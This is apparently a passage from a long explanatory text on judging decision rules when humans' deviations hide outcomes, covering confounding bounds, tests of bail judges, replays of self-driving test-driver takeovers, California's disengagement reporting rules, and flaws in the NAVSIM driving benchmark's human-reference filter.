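*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example with a larger Γ. Restated in terms of patients, half gain 2 if treated and nothing if untreated, while the other half gain 1 if untreated and nothing if treated. The record doesn't distinguish the two groups, but doctors choose the better option for each group 80% of the time, so the average gain under their decisions is 1.2. An AI that treated everyone would achieve an average of 1.0. But the patients whom doctors treated gained 1.6 on average, so an evaluator who ignored hidden information would expect the AI to achieve 1.6 and would prefer it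 to the doctors.

Gao and Yin describe this example as Γ = 4. At that limit, the worst case for the AI is a gain of 1.0, so a cautious evaluator would keep the doctors. But their Γ compares a patient's odds of treatment with the overall odds for everyone with the same record. The odds for the two kinds of patient differ by a factor of 16. An evaluator who borrows a value of Γ from another study needs to check how that study defines it.

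### Leaving out the cases that cancel

Comparing the number of cases found in the two groups of 100 avoids a common source of needless doubt about the verdict. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that calculating separate ranges for the doctors' and the rule's overall accuracy, then comparing those ranges, makes the verdict look less certain than it is.

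Suppose the hospital saw 1,000 patients, including 600 whom neither the doctors nor the rule would test. If tested patients who resembled those 600 had a disease rate of 10%, then at Γ = 2 between 32 and 109 of the 600 could be sick. Each healthy patient among them counts as a correct decision for both the doctors and the rule.

With separate ranges for the rule and the doctors, the difference runs from about 87 fewer correct decisions under the rule to 131 more. To get 131, the evaluator has to make contradictory assumptions: that 32 of the 600 people are sick when scoring the rule, and that 109 of the same 600 are sick when scoring the doctors.

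Guerdan and colleagues' solution is to calculate the difference directly. The 600 add the same amount to both scores, as do the 200 whom both would test, so only the disputed patients remain:

difference in correct decisions = 2 × (cases among the rule's 100 − 30)

The factor of 2 arises because each extra sick patient among the rule's 100 is both a correct decision for the rule and an error for the doctors. At Γ = 2, the difference runs from 10 fewer correct decisions to 54 more. The verdict is in doubt from a Γ of about 1.56 with this direct calculation, compared with about 1.14 with separate ranges. In simulated data, Guerdan and colleagues found a similar improvement for the share of positive cases that each side would select. The direct calculation could establish a difference up to a limit of 2.3, while separate ranges could do so only up to 1.4.

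The cancellation is exact for accuracy and for any other score that gives each combination of decision and outcome a fixed value. It is only partial for the share of sick patients tested, because the 600 affect the total number of sick patients, which can change the size of the difference but not which side is ahead. No cancellation is needed for the share of tested patients who turn out to be sick, because that calculation excludes patients whom neither side would test.

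The method works with several kinds of assumption about the missing outcomes, including those that underlie comparisons of lenient and strict judges. When it uses Γ, it limits rates instead of odds. At Γ = 2, a rate of 40% among tested patients allows a rate of 20% to 80% among the untested. Limiting the odds would give a narrower range of 25% to 57%.

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to a programme that gives extra care to high-risk patients. Doctors decided whom to enrol after seeing an algorithm's risk score and dealing with the patient. The alternative policy enrolled patients by a cut-off on predicted cost alone. They used a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records that Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues released in 2019.

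The comparison measured what share of the patients left out under each policy would be left out correctly. With a limit of 1.2 on hidden information, the algorithm alone did worse than doctors with the algorithm in every group except white patients under 65. Separate ranges gave a clear answer only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected cost if leaving out a sick patient is ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one.

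Guerdan and colleagues say that these results do not conclusively assess either policy. In the full data, only about 1% of patients had been enrolled, so almost all the outcomes were missing and the ranges were too wide to be useful. The researchers therefore used a smaller sample of all 452 enrolled patients and 2,000 others, which raised the enrolled share to 18%. A limit of 1.2 is also strict for doctors who had met the patients. The application shows how much uncertainty the cancellation can remove, but an evaluator of the real programme would have faced much wider ranges.

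### Averaging over possible strengths

Γ gives a worst case and treats every amount of hidden information up to the limit alike. Jung and colleagues instead took a Bayesian approach to their bail data. They started with a probability for each possible strength of the hidden information and updated these probabilities using the log.

Their model gives each defendant a hidden score, which might stand for demeanour in court. The score can affect the judge's decision to set bail, the defendant's chance of missing court if released without bail, and that chance if the judge sets bail. The size of each effect can vary between ten groups of defendants, sorted by predicted risk. The model averages over the combinations of effects that fit the log and produces a band that should contain the true result of a rule with 95% probability.

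Judges in the data released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants missed court. Even after allowing for hidden information, Jung and colleagues found rules that would release more people with fewer missed appearances. The bands were narrow for rules close to the judges' practice and widened as rules departed from it. For rules that released almost everyone, an estimate that ignored hidden information fell below the band, which suggests it was too optimistic.

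To test the method, they built artificial data in which they knew how each defendant would behave under either decision. They then hid most of the recorded factors. One version kept only age, another kept age and gender, and a third also kept the number of missed court dates. In all three, the bands contained the true results and were narrower when less was hidden.

They also tried an older method that sets fixed limits, much as Γ does. They let a hidden factor either double or triple both the odds of bail and the odds of missing court. The resulting ranges often missed the true results and stayed about equally wide regardless of how much information was hidden. An evaluator who picks a round number such as 2 without checking it against the data could make the same mistake.

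The test somewhat favoured the Bayesian model, because the artificial outcomes came from equations similar to its own. The hidden factors were also ones that a court had thought worth recording. When a log fits two opposite worlds equally well, the model cannot identify the real one from the log, and the band depends on the starting probabilities and the form of the equations. Jung and colleagues found that changing the starting probabilities made little difference, but this does not test the equations. Γ makes the key assumption easier to see, since a reader who disagrees with a limit of 2 can look up the result for 3.

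### Whether any hidden information could justify the choices

An evaluator can also ask whether any hidden information, within stated limits, would make a person's choices reasonable. Rambachan's test of New York judges does this without requiring the evaluator to know what a judge noticed in court or how harmful the judge considers a missed appearance.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants from a high-risk group, and 40% of those released miss court. The judge also detains some defendants from a low-risk group, and at most 25% of those detained would have missed court. If the judge releases everyone below some level of risk, that level must be at least 40%, since some of the released defendants were at least that risky. But it must also be at most 25%, since some of the detained defendants were no riskier than that. Private information can't resolve this contradiction, because the rates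 already reflect whatever the judge used to choose whom to release.

The judge could still be consistent by applying different standards to the two groups, so the evaluator compares only defendants who share the characteristics allowed to affect the standard. Within each such set, the choices are defensible only if:

highest rate of missed court among released defendants in any risk group ≤ lowest upper limit on that rate among detained defendants in any risk group

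The upper limits on the right come from comparing judges who differ in leniency. Rambachan also tried a limit more like Γ, by assuming that detained defendants would miss court at no more than a chosen multiple of the rate among released defendants. The results were similar.

The main test covered the 25 judges with the most cases, 243,118 in total. Rambachan sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk, based on how people released by other judges had behaved. He then compared released defendants from the riskier half with detained defendants from the safer half.

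| Characteristics allowed to affect a judge's standard | Judges who failed |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 32% |

These figures include a correction for testing many judges at once. Without it, about half of the judges failed. Twenty percent is only five of the 25 judges, but it is a lower limit on the share who make mistakes. A judge who makes mistakes can still pass if the mistakes don't show up as a contradiction between risk groups, or if the judge has too few cases for the contradiction to be clear.

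The test treats each judge separately, so judges can differ in both their aims and their private information. Rambachan points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions, so their comparison had to assume that judges were alike in both respects. A judge could still fail the test because their standard depended on something outside the allowed list, such as whether the defendant had a job or children to look after.

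Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. He combined the share of defendants detained with the share of released defendants who missed court, and assumed the worst about outcomes nobody had seen. If the algorithm decided only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, results were never worse than the judges' and were up to 20% better. If it decided every case, they could be up to 25% worse, depending on the relative weight given to missed appearances and detention. The judges may have had useful information about defendants in the middle of the risk range. But an algorithm that decides every case also departs from the judges more often, so the worst-case assumption about unseen outcomes counts more heavily against it.

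## Reading test drivers' takeovers of self-driving cars

When a test driver takes over a self-driving car, an evaluator can try to work out what the car would have done if left alone. The car records its own movements and the traffic around it, so a computer can simulate the drive from the moment of the takeover. Evaluators cannot rerun events this way to find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

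Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often put a trained driver behind the wheel to watch and step in. In this case the driving software is the rule, and the driver deviates from it each time they override the software. The driver may have seen a child the sensors missed between two parked cars, or may have been nervous without good reason.

### What counts as a disengagement

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test. Sometimes the car starts the switch. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that rounding errors had made the driving system shut down, and that the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds. Nobody chose to overrule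 the software, so an evaluator of human judgement should set cases like this aside. The relevant disengagements are takeovers, which the test driver starts.

A test driver may take over when there is no danger, for example to end a shift or because the car is driving too cautiously. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the driver decides that the pedestrian is not trying to cross and takes over to get back up to speed. The driver may well have hidden information from the way the pedestrian is standing, but using it only saves a few seconds.

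Until 2026, California required companies with a testing permit to report each year how many miles their cars had driven themselves, when disengagements happened and why. For cars with a test driver, a disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. So before filing, a company had to decide whether safety had required each takeover, which is much of what an evaluator would want to find out. A company that thought its driver had overreacted could argue that the takeover did not count.

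The stated causes are little help with the rest. Suppose a company reports that a test driver took over because "another car cut in". The test driver may have seen the other driver looking down at a phone, which the software couldn't detect. Or the test driver may have seen only what the sensors recorded and disliked how close the other car was. The stated cause fits both cases, much like the reasons doctors chose from a menu when they overrode drug warnings.

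### Why miles per takeover is a poor score

California's Department of Motor Vehicles released the last annual reports on February 20, 2026 (California DMV, 2026). They cover the twelve months to the end of November 2025, when test cars drove more than 9 million miles. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, counted about 3.3 million of those miles for Waymo, 1.2 million for Zoox and 157,561 for Nuro. Nuro reported 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles, compared with 103 disengagements the year before. Consumer Watchdog treated the figures as a bad sign for a robotaxi that Nuro was about to launch with Uber and Lucid.

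A rise in disengagements may be a bad sign, but a company that moves its cars to busier streets, or tells its drivers to take fewer chances with a new model, will also report more of them, even if its software has improved.

Suppose a car makes a few serious mistakes in every 10,000 miles, and its drivers catch all of them. It also gets into situations that look risky but that it would have handled safely. How often the drivers take over in those depends on their nerves and their instructions:

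| Per 10,000 miles | Serious mistakes | Harmless scares | Scares that lead to a takeover | All takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets, drivers told to wait | 2 | 100 | 5 | 7 | 1,429 |
| City streets, drivers told to act if in doubt | 2 | 100 | 50 | 52 | 192 |
| Quiet suburb, worse software, drivers told to wait | 4 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 |

The first two rows describe the same car on the same streets, but it looks seven times worse in the second. The car in the third row makes twice as many serious mistakes as the others but has the best score. A company that cares about its ranking also has a reason to tell drivers to wait before taking over, which is dangerous if they then react too late to a real mistake.

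Statewide totals are no easier to interpret. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that test cars drove 4.5 million miles in the year to November 2024, 12% of them with nobody at the wheel. A year later, the driverless share was nearly half, and those cars have no test driver to take over. Disengagement reports also left out cars in commercial service. Much of the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 would therefore not have appeared in them.

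### What California asks for now

On April 28, 2026, California adopted new rules that ended disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had told the department that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, especially during tests, and the department agreed.

The department described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The definition in the Assembly's paper is narrower and covers only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If the reports included many routine takeovers, companies were reporting more than that definition required, and a stricter reading of the old rule might have fixed part of the problem.

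Companies that test with a driver must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction or degradation that stops the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The monthly reports give the time, the coordinates and the cause, with categories that include software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users.

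It is unclear how much anyone will learn about the cause. In one passage, the department asks for a description that a non-technical reader could follow, but in its reply to an industry association, it says that companies can pick from the list of categories instead of writing a narrative. It can ask for more information about a particular failure.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release announcing the rules, says that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months. Companies must start reporting system failures 120 days after the effective date. If the 120 days began on April 28, they ended on August 26, 2026.

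The new question is reasonable for a regulator that wants to know whether the equipment works, but it is much less useful for finding out whether test drivers see things the software misses. Suppose a driver notices a child behind a parked van, takes over and brakes hard, and nobody is hurt. If the software was working as designed but had not detected the child, the company could conclude that it had no system failure to report.

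The new reports of hard braking might not include the case either, because they cover sharp slowdowns only while the car is driving itself, and here the human was braking. They are also limited to roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

Several companies wanted the new reporting duty to be even narrower. Waymo asked to report only failures likely to end a trip immediately, and Nuro wanted to leave out planned disengagements and test scenarios. The department refused both requests. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, warned that the definition was vague enough to bring back disengagement reporting by accident. The department replied that the change would focus reports on "objective, safety-critical events rather than subjective driver actions". But the company will usually still have to decide whether a driver reacted to a failure or to a hunch.

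At a public hearing on the rules in June 2025, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance described Waymo cars making illegal turns and failing to yield. He urged the state to keep strong reporting on disengagements and braking because both offer insight into how the cars perform. The department did not propose dropping the disengagement reports until that December. It told Gruberg in writing that the replacement reflects safety-critical incidents more accurately.

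In December 2025, San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments asked the state to keep making data on individual road events available for independent research. The state answered that it may publish aggregate figures, but that raw reports could reveal trade secrets or personal data. Outside researchers may therefore lose access to the individual cases as well as to the old category.

Gruberg's point has some merit. The old reports could not be used to rank companies reliably, but they included takeovers in which nothing had malfunctioned, which are the ones most likely to involve hidden information. An evaluator could have used them as a list of cases to investigate, but would always have needed the company's own recordings to investigate them.

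### How a replay works

With those recordings, a company can estimate the counterfactual outcome of a takeover. Schwall and colleagues, who work at Waymo, set out how the company did this for its 2019 test drives:

1. Load the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, along with what its sensors recorded.
2. Run the driving software from that point and simulate where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
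3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it does, replace that road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved, and check again.
5. If there is still contact, estimate how severe it would have been from the speed and angle of the impact and what the car hit.

Step 4 is needed because other people react to what the car does. In the example of the timid car, the driver behind never slowed down, because the test driver's takeover made it unnecessary. If the simulated car slows for the pedestrian while the recorded car behind keeps its speed, the two will appear to collide, though a real driver would probably have braked. Benchmarks that score AI plans against logged human driving have the same problem.

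Waymo ran each replay with the software version the car had been using at the time. Its engineers had since used the 2019 takeovers to improve the software, so replays with a newer version would have tested it on situations that had already helped shape it. Schwall and colleagues say that presenting those results could have been misleading.

### What Waymo found

The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained driver on board, plus 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

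| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Some risk of injury, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Some risk of injury, airbag in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality. In both, the test driver took over but the car still collided. The collision was somewhat worse in the simulation without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted that version. One of the 18 actual contacts happened in a driverless car. If the simulations are right, the cars with test drivers would have had 46 contacts without the takeovers, and the drivers prevented 27 of them and made 2 milder.

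The drivers' contribution depended heavily on the type of collision. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, somebody drove into the back of the Waymo car, which the person driving the car in front can do little to prevent. Collisions at an angle, mostly with turning or crossing traffic, occurred 14 times in simulation but only once in reality. Nearly all 47 events involved a traffic violation or other error by another road user.

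In four of the angled cases, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another car tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over each time. These takeovers look like good decisions, because in the simulations the software went ahead with the turn and the cars collided.

A contact in a replay is weaker evidence of hidden information, because step 3 can find a collision only with something whose position the car recorded. It tends to show that the driver made better use of something the sensors also picked up, or noticed it sooner. In two other simulated crashes, something blocked the line of sight between the Waymo car and a vehicle pulling out of a driveway. The test drivers avoided both, perhaps because they had spotted a clue before the other vehicle came into view.

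Schwall and colleagues also report that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. This is not strong evidence that drivers nearly always take over needlessly, because the figure includes disengagements for any reason, and they say that only a tiny fraction were related to safety. If 29 contacts make up less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles or so.

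Suppose drivers took over 30,000 times, and 1 in 100 of those takeovers was for safety. That would be 300 safety takeovers. If all 29 simulated contacts were among them, the car would have hit something or been hit in nearly 10% of the cases where the driver was worried. An evaluator needs the true share, which could be higher or lower.

### What a simulation can miss

The most serious gap is that the replay leaves out anything the sensors missed, which may be the hidden information the driver acted on. If the sensors failed to pick up the child behind the van, the simulated car drives through the spot where the child was standing, and the replay shows no contact. The takeover then looks unnecessary, even though the driver was right. A recording from a separate camera, or the driver's own account, might reveal the error.

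Waymo's treatment of other road users also leans toward finding fewer collisions. Waymo applies its model of human reactions only after the first check has found an overlap, so the model can rule out a collision but can't add one that the first check missed. That check relies on recorded movements, which are partly responses to the takeover. For example, a cyclist may have stayed in lane because the test driver slowed down and left room. If the car had kept going, the cyclist might have swerved around a pothole and into its path.

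The simulations can also exaggerate danger. In one case, late at night, another vehicle came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. The simulated car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. This result depends on Waymo's assumption that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have stayed on the same path. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations can err in either direction, and call them informative but not definitive.

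An evaluator can test a simulator by comparing its predictions with what the car and the traffic did in moments when nobody took over. Good results would be reassuring, but the selective labels problem remains, because drivers take over in unusual moments. A simulator that predicts ordinary traffic well may do badly when someone is driving on the wrong side of the road.

Waymo also had a stake in the results. It ran the simulations, and its models of human reactions are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the 29 cases with slower or more distracted drivers. On the other hand, it published contacts that it could have left out to look better, since nobody else would have known about them. These include 13 with some risk of injury that appeared only in simulation or were milder in reality. An outside group with access to the recordings and its own model of how people react could provide stronger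 evidence.

### Judging the driver from a replay

The driver may have been right to take over even if an accurate replay ends without contact, because the driver had to decide before knowing what everyone else on the road would do.

Suppose test drivers take over in 20 similar situations, in each of which the car would otherwise have had a 5% chance of hitting a cyclist. Waymo's published results come from models that give a single response to each situation. If that response is the cyclist's most likely one, all 20 replays will end without contact, even though the takeovers prevented one collision on average. Simulating many possible reactions could estimate the 5% chance directly, and Schwall and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement.

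Most unnecessary takeovers do very little harm, while a collision with a cyclist may be fatal. A good test driver should therefore take over many times for every collision prevented, so most replays of that driver's takeovers will show no contact. The same will be true of a nervous driver who knows nothing that the software does not, so we cannot tell the two apart by the share of replays without contact.

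Comparing drivers is more promising, for the same reason that comparing lenient and strict judges helped. If a company assigns routes and shifts more or less at random, its drivers face similar traffic. If two of them take over equally often, but replays of one driver's takeovers end in simulated contact more often, that driver is better at picking the dangerous moments. This would hold even if both drivers are very cautious, although the replays would still miss anything the sensors failed to record.

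Contacts are too rare to rely on alone, since Waymo found only 29 in a year of test driving. An evaluator would also have to count near misses in the replays, for example by measuring how close the simulated car came to a cyclist. Waymo looks for near misses when it analyses takeovers, but the 2020 figures cover only contacts. Good results would also be weak evidence about ordinary motorists, because Waymo picks its test drivers for their driving records and trains them in defensive driving, and their only task while the car drives itself is to watch.

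## Excusing the AI whenever the human broke the same rule: a driving benchmark

Replaying takeovers one at a time takes a lot of work, so an evaluator with thousands of deviations may prefer a blanket policy. One such policy is agreement scoring, which counts every deviation as an error. The opposite policy is to presume that every deviation was justified. NAVSIM, a benchmark for comparing driving AIs, uses this second policy. If the human driver broke a rule in a scene, an AI can break the same rule there without losing points.

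### How NAVSIM scores a path

NAVSIM's scenes come from recordings of people driving in cities. The AI, called a planner, receives camera images, the car's speed and recent movements, and a command to go left, right or straight on. It outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives a virtual car along that path, and automatic checks score the result. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the current version, which includes these checks:

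| Check | What counts as a violation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | The car leaves the lanes, intersections and parking areas | Multiplies it by 0 |
| Traffic lights | A corner of the car enters the zone of a red light | Multiplies it by 0 |
| Driving direction | Outside intersections, the car travels 2 metres or more against the traffic within one second | Multiplies it by ½, or by 0 from 6 metres |
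| Lane keeping | Outside intersections, the car's centre stays over 0.5 metres from the lane's centreline for more than 2 seconds | Costs up to 2 points out of 16 |

A fifth check, for collisions that are the car's fault, also multiplies the score by 0 or ½. The rest of the score is a weighted average:

score = collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights × (5 × safety margin + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort + 2 × consistency) / 16

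The safety margin checks how soon the car would hit something if it kept its current speed and direction. Consistency measures how smoothly one plan follows from the last. Every component lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the total by 100.

Before combining the components, NAVSIM applies a human-reference filter to each one:

filtered component = 1 if the human scored 0 on it, and the AI's own score otherwise

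Suppose a parked van blocks part of a lane. The human passes it at 8 metres per second, with the car's centre just over the middle line for three seconds. That is 8 metres against the traffic in one second, so the human scores 0 for direction, and also 0 for lane keeping. Three planners that do everything else perfectly would score as follows:

| Planner's path | Without the filter | With the filter |
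|---|---|---|
| Passes the van as the human did | 0 | 1 |
| Waits behind the van, making 20% of the possible progress | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Moves into the oncoming lane and stays there, hitting nobody | 0 | 1 |

The filter keeps the benchmark from rewarding a planner for sitting behind a parked van. But it also gives a planner that drives on the wrong side for no reason the same score as one that passes the van and returns to its lane.

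The filter's threshold is also odd, because it applies only when the human scores 0. If the human had passed the van at 5 metres per second, the direction score would have been ½, and a planner that copied this slower manoeuvre exactly would have lost half its score.

### Why the benchmark has a filter

Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid penalising planners for mistakes in the data or for sensible driving, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes two real cases. In one, a truck hid a traffic light that the dataset listed as red, but people who looked through the surrounding video frames found that it had been green. In the other, a driver on a narrow turn passed close to a stationary car, a safe and common manoeuvre that failed the safety-margin check.

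They also warned that the filter could overlook important failures, because "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety", and left this trade-off for later work to study. Two studies in 2026 examined parts of it.

### A fault that the filter hid

In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (August 2026), Wei, Yu and colleagues tested NAVSIM with a planner that ignores all other road users. It receives the car's current speed and drives straight ahead. On 12,146 scenes it scored 79.6. The path the human drove, entered as if it were a planner's, scored 74.0. PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner that knows where the other vehicles are, scored 67.1.

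The trouble came from how NAVSIM works out the speeds and steering that would produce a planner's path, which is a list of positions. It does this by solving a set of equations, and with the combination of software that Wei and colleagues tested, a standard numerical routine sometimes gave absurd solutions. In one case it put the car's starting speed at −491 metres per second, when the right answer was about 12.5, and the simulated car ended up kilometres from the road.

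The same calculation also misplaced the human's path, typically by about 7 kilometres. The human therefore appeared to break the drivable-area, direction and lane-keeping rules in almost every scene, so the filter excused every planner from them. For the blind planner, the filter changed more than 99.9% of the results on these three checks from fail to pass.

The ranking therefore depended on the remaining components, such as collisions. These did little to separate good drivers from bad ones, since a car far from the road has few others to hit. The blind planner failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes and the human in 10.7%, perhaps because the fault usually moved the blind planner's car much farther away.

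Wei and colleagues then removed the fault and the filter in turn:

| Numerical fault | Filter | Human's path | Blind planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 74.0 | 79.6 |
| Present | Off | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bypassed | On | 88.9 | 13.3 |

Calculating speeds directly from the positions, for both the human and the planner, bypassed the fault. The blind planner then scored far below the human, even though the filter was still on. The fault therefore started the problem, and the filter spread its effects by giving planners credit when the human was wrongly marked as failing. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, replacing only the faulty routine also put the blind planner last.

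The middle row shows that presuming humans are right can also hide errors in the benchmark. The scores looked plausible with the filter on, but without it the human scored zero, which would have made anyone running the benchmark suspect a bug. These deviations were recording errors, and a human who seems to leave the road in nearly every scene is a strong sign of one. Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers report how often the filter changes a result, along with their software versions and the score of a blind planner.

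It is unclear how many published results the fault affected, because researchers rarely report which numerical software they used. Wei and colleagues draw no conclusion about the official leaderboard. They also say the filter prevents real false alarms, since the human's path can score zero without it. The zeros in their own test are weak evidence for this because they came from runs with the fault, but the mislabelled traffic light is better evidence.

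### From scoring rule to training signal

A benchmark's scoring rule can also affect how planners learn. One common kind of planner generates many candidate paths, predicts how each would do on the benchmark's checks, and picks the best. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses among 64 candidates this way, using a predictor trained on the benchmark's component scores. If the filter changes those scores before training, the predictor learns to rate the excused paths highly.

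In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in the published training labels for GTRS-Dense, a planner that chooses from a fixed set of 16,384 candidate paths. The labels record which candidates pass each check in each scene. When the human scored 0 on a check, the program that wrote the labels marked all 16,384 candidates as passing it. Guo and colleagues reran the program without this step and compared the two sets of labels.

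The human failed at least one check in 12,576 of the 103,288 scenes. In 11,237 of those, or 10.9% of all scenes, the filter erased a distinction between candidates that is used in training. In the rest, every candidate had failed the check along with the human, so there was no distinction to erase.

Most of the excused failures were in lane keeping, and the filter usually reversed most of the labels for a scene. In the median case, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had failed before filtering. The numerical fault from August did not cause this. Changing the routine did not change any of the human scores, and no simulated human path strayed more than 6 metres from the recorded one.

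The changes covered only 1.4% of labels, but the planner's predictions were much worse where labels had been changed. Guo and colleagues measured how often the planner's lane-keeping predictions ranked a path that passes the check above one that fails it. The typical figure was 98% on test scenes where the human had kept to the lane and 71% where the human had not, compared with 50% for guessing. The two groups had similar numbers of failing paths, so the gap does not simply reflect how many paths there were to reject.

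### Retraining without the excuse

Guo and colleagues then continued training the planner for 300 steps, in three versions. One kept the published labels. Another used the restored labels, in which a failing path counts as failing whatever the human did. The last version abstained, which meant leaving out a check's labels wherever the human had failed it. They trained each version three times with different random seeds, and scored all the results with the filter off. This table gives the differences from the published labels, in points out of 100:

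| | Restored labels | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, all scenes | +0.8 to +1.0 | +0.2 to +0.3 |
| Lane keeping, scenes where the human failed a check | +2.5 to +3.5 | No clear difference |
| Consistency, scenes where the human failed a check | −7.6 to −6.3 | No clear difference |
| Overall score, all scenes | No clear difference | No clear difference |

With the restored labels, the planner kept to its lane more often but changed its plans more abruptly. The overall score did not separate the two versions. Lane keeping and consistency each have a weight of 2/16, so over all scenes, an average gain of 0.9 points in lane keeping adds about 0.1 to the total, and an average loss of 2.3 points in consistency subtracts about 0.3. The net change of about −0.2 is smaller than the largest gap, 0.28, between runs that differed only in their random seed. Someone looking only at the overall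 score would conclude that the filter makes no difference to training.

Better lane keeping is not necessarily better driving in these scenes. If the human left the lane to pass a van, a planner that stays in the lane may be stuck behind it. Guo and colleagues measured how far the drivers strayed, but their figures do not show why. The restored labels treat every human deviation as an error, which is as much a blanket policy as excusing every one. The planner's behaviour changed only slightly. Where the human had failed a check, the planner's paths moved an average of 5 to 8 centimetres farther from the human's.

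### What one departure can justify

The filter takes a fact about the human's path and applies it to every path in the scene. This is right for the traffic light behind the truck, because the light was green for everyone and any path through it was legal, even one very different from the human's.

The parked van justifies only crossing the middle line next to it and coming back afterwards. It does not justify crossing earlier than necessary, staying on the wrong side, or swerving the other way onto somebody's lawn. The drivable-area check would still catch the swerve onto the lawn, because the human passed that check. If the human drifted out of the lane while looking at a phone, that deviation is no reason to excuse the AI's.

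In the lane-keeping data, the filter often seems to excuse deviations much larger than the human's. The excused candidates' maximum distance from the centreline had a median of 6.09 metres, compared with 1.43 metres for the human drivers. In nearly a third of these scenes, the human never strayed more than a metre from the centreline. Only 9.1% of the excused candidates stayed within half a metre of the human's path throughout. Guo and colleagues also reran the lane-keeping check with the human's path as the centreline, and 64.0% of the excused candidates still failed, so the human's reason for leaving the centre of the lane does not explain most of these paths.

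Before any forgiveness, 82.4% of them also failed at least one other check, so many would have scored badly anyway, which limits the damage to the overall score. But the planner learns to predict each check separately, so it can still learn something false about lane keeping from a path that leaves the road.

### Alternatives to blanket forgiveness

The evaluator could abstain from judging a rule wherever the human broke it. The planner would then get no training signal for that rule, whereas the filter's "pass" label trains it to treat the path as acceptable. But abstaining recovered little of what the filter had erased. On test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, the planner ranked passing paths above failing ones about 73% of the time when trained with abstention, compared with 72% with the published labels and 83% with the restored ones.

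An evaluator cannot easily abstain from judging a planner on a rule the human broke. *WA-JEPA* (2026), which describes a driving model tested on NAVSIM, points out that the filter cancels a penalty but keeps the scene. The checks for traffic lights and driving direction are multiplied together, so leaving one out has the same effect as setting it to 1, and the planner would get the same credit as before. For lane keeping, the evaluator could drop the 2 points and divide by 14 instead of 16. A planner that makes half the possible progress and is otherwise perfect would then score 0.82 instead of 0.84. Dropping the whole scene would remove the credit, but also the evidence about how the planner handles obstructions.

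Reporting the score both with and without the filter is more informative. Before retraining, GTRS-Dense scored 90.0 with the filter and 86.6 without it. If some of the excuses are deserved and others are not, its true score lies between the two. Reporting both scores takes no extra labelling and shows how much of a result depends on presuming that the human was right. *MORE* (2026), a paper on another driving model, was published in October, after both audits, and still uses the official filter.

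Another option is to excuse a path only if it is close to the human's. With a limit of half a metre, 9.1% of the lane-keeping candidates now excused would still be excused. That figure would be 36% if the limit were instead the lane-keeping check applied around the human's path. The planner that copies the human past the van would still be excused, but the one that stays on the wrong side would not.

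One problem with a limit on distance is that, as Ang and colleagues note, a path some distance from the recorded one may still be valid and score well. For example, a planner might give the van more room, or wait for a gap and pass it two seconds later. Distance is also the wrong test when a traffic light is mislabelled, because even a very different path would be legal. Nor does the limit address human error, since an AI that drifted just as a distracted driver did would still be excused.

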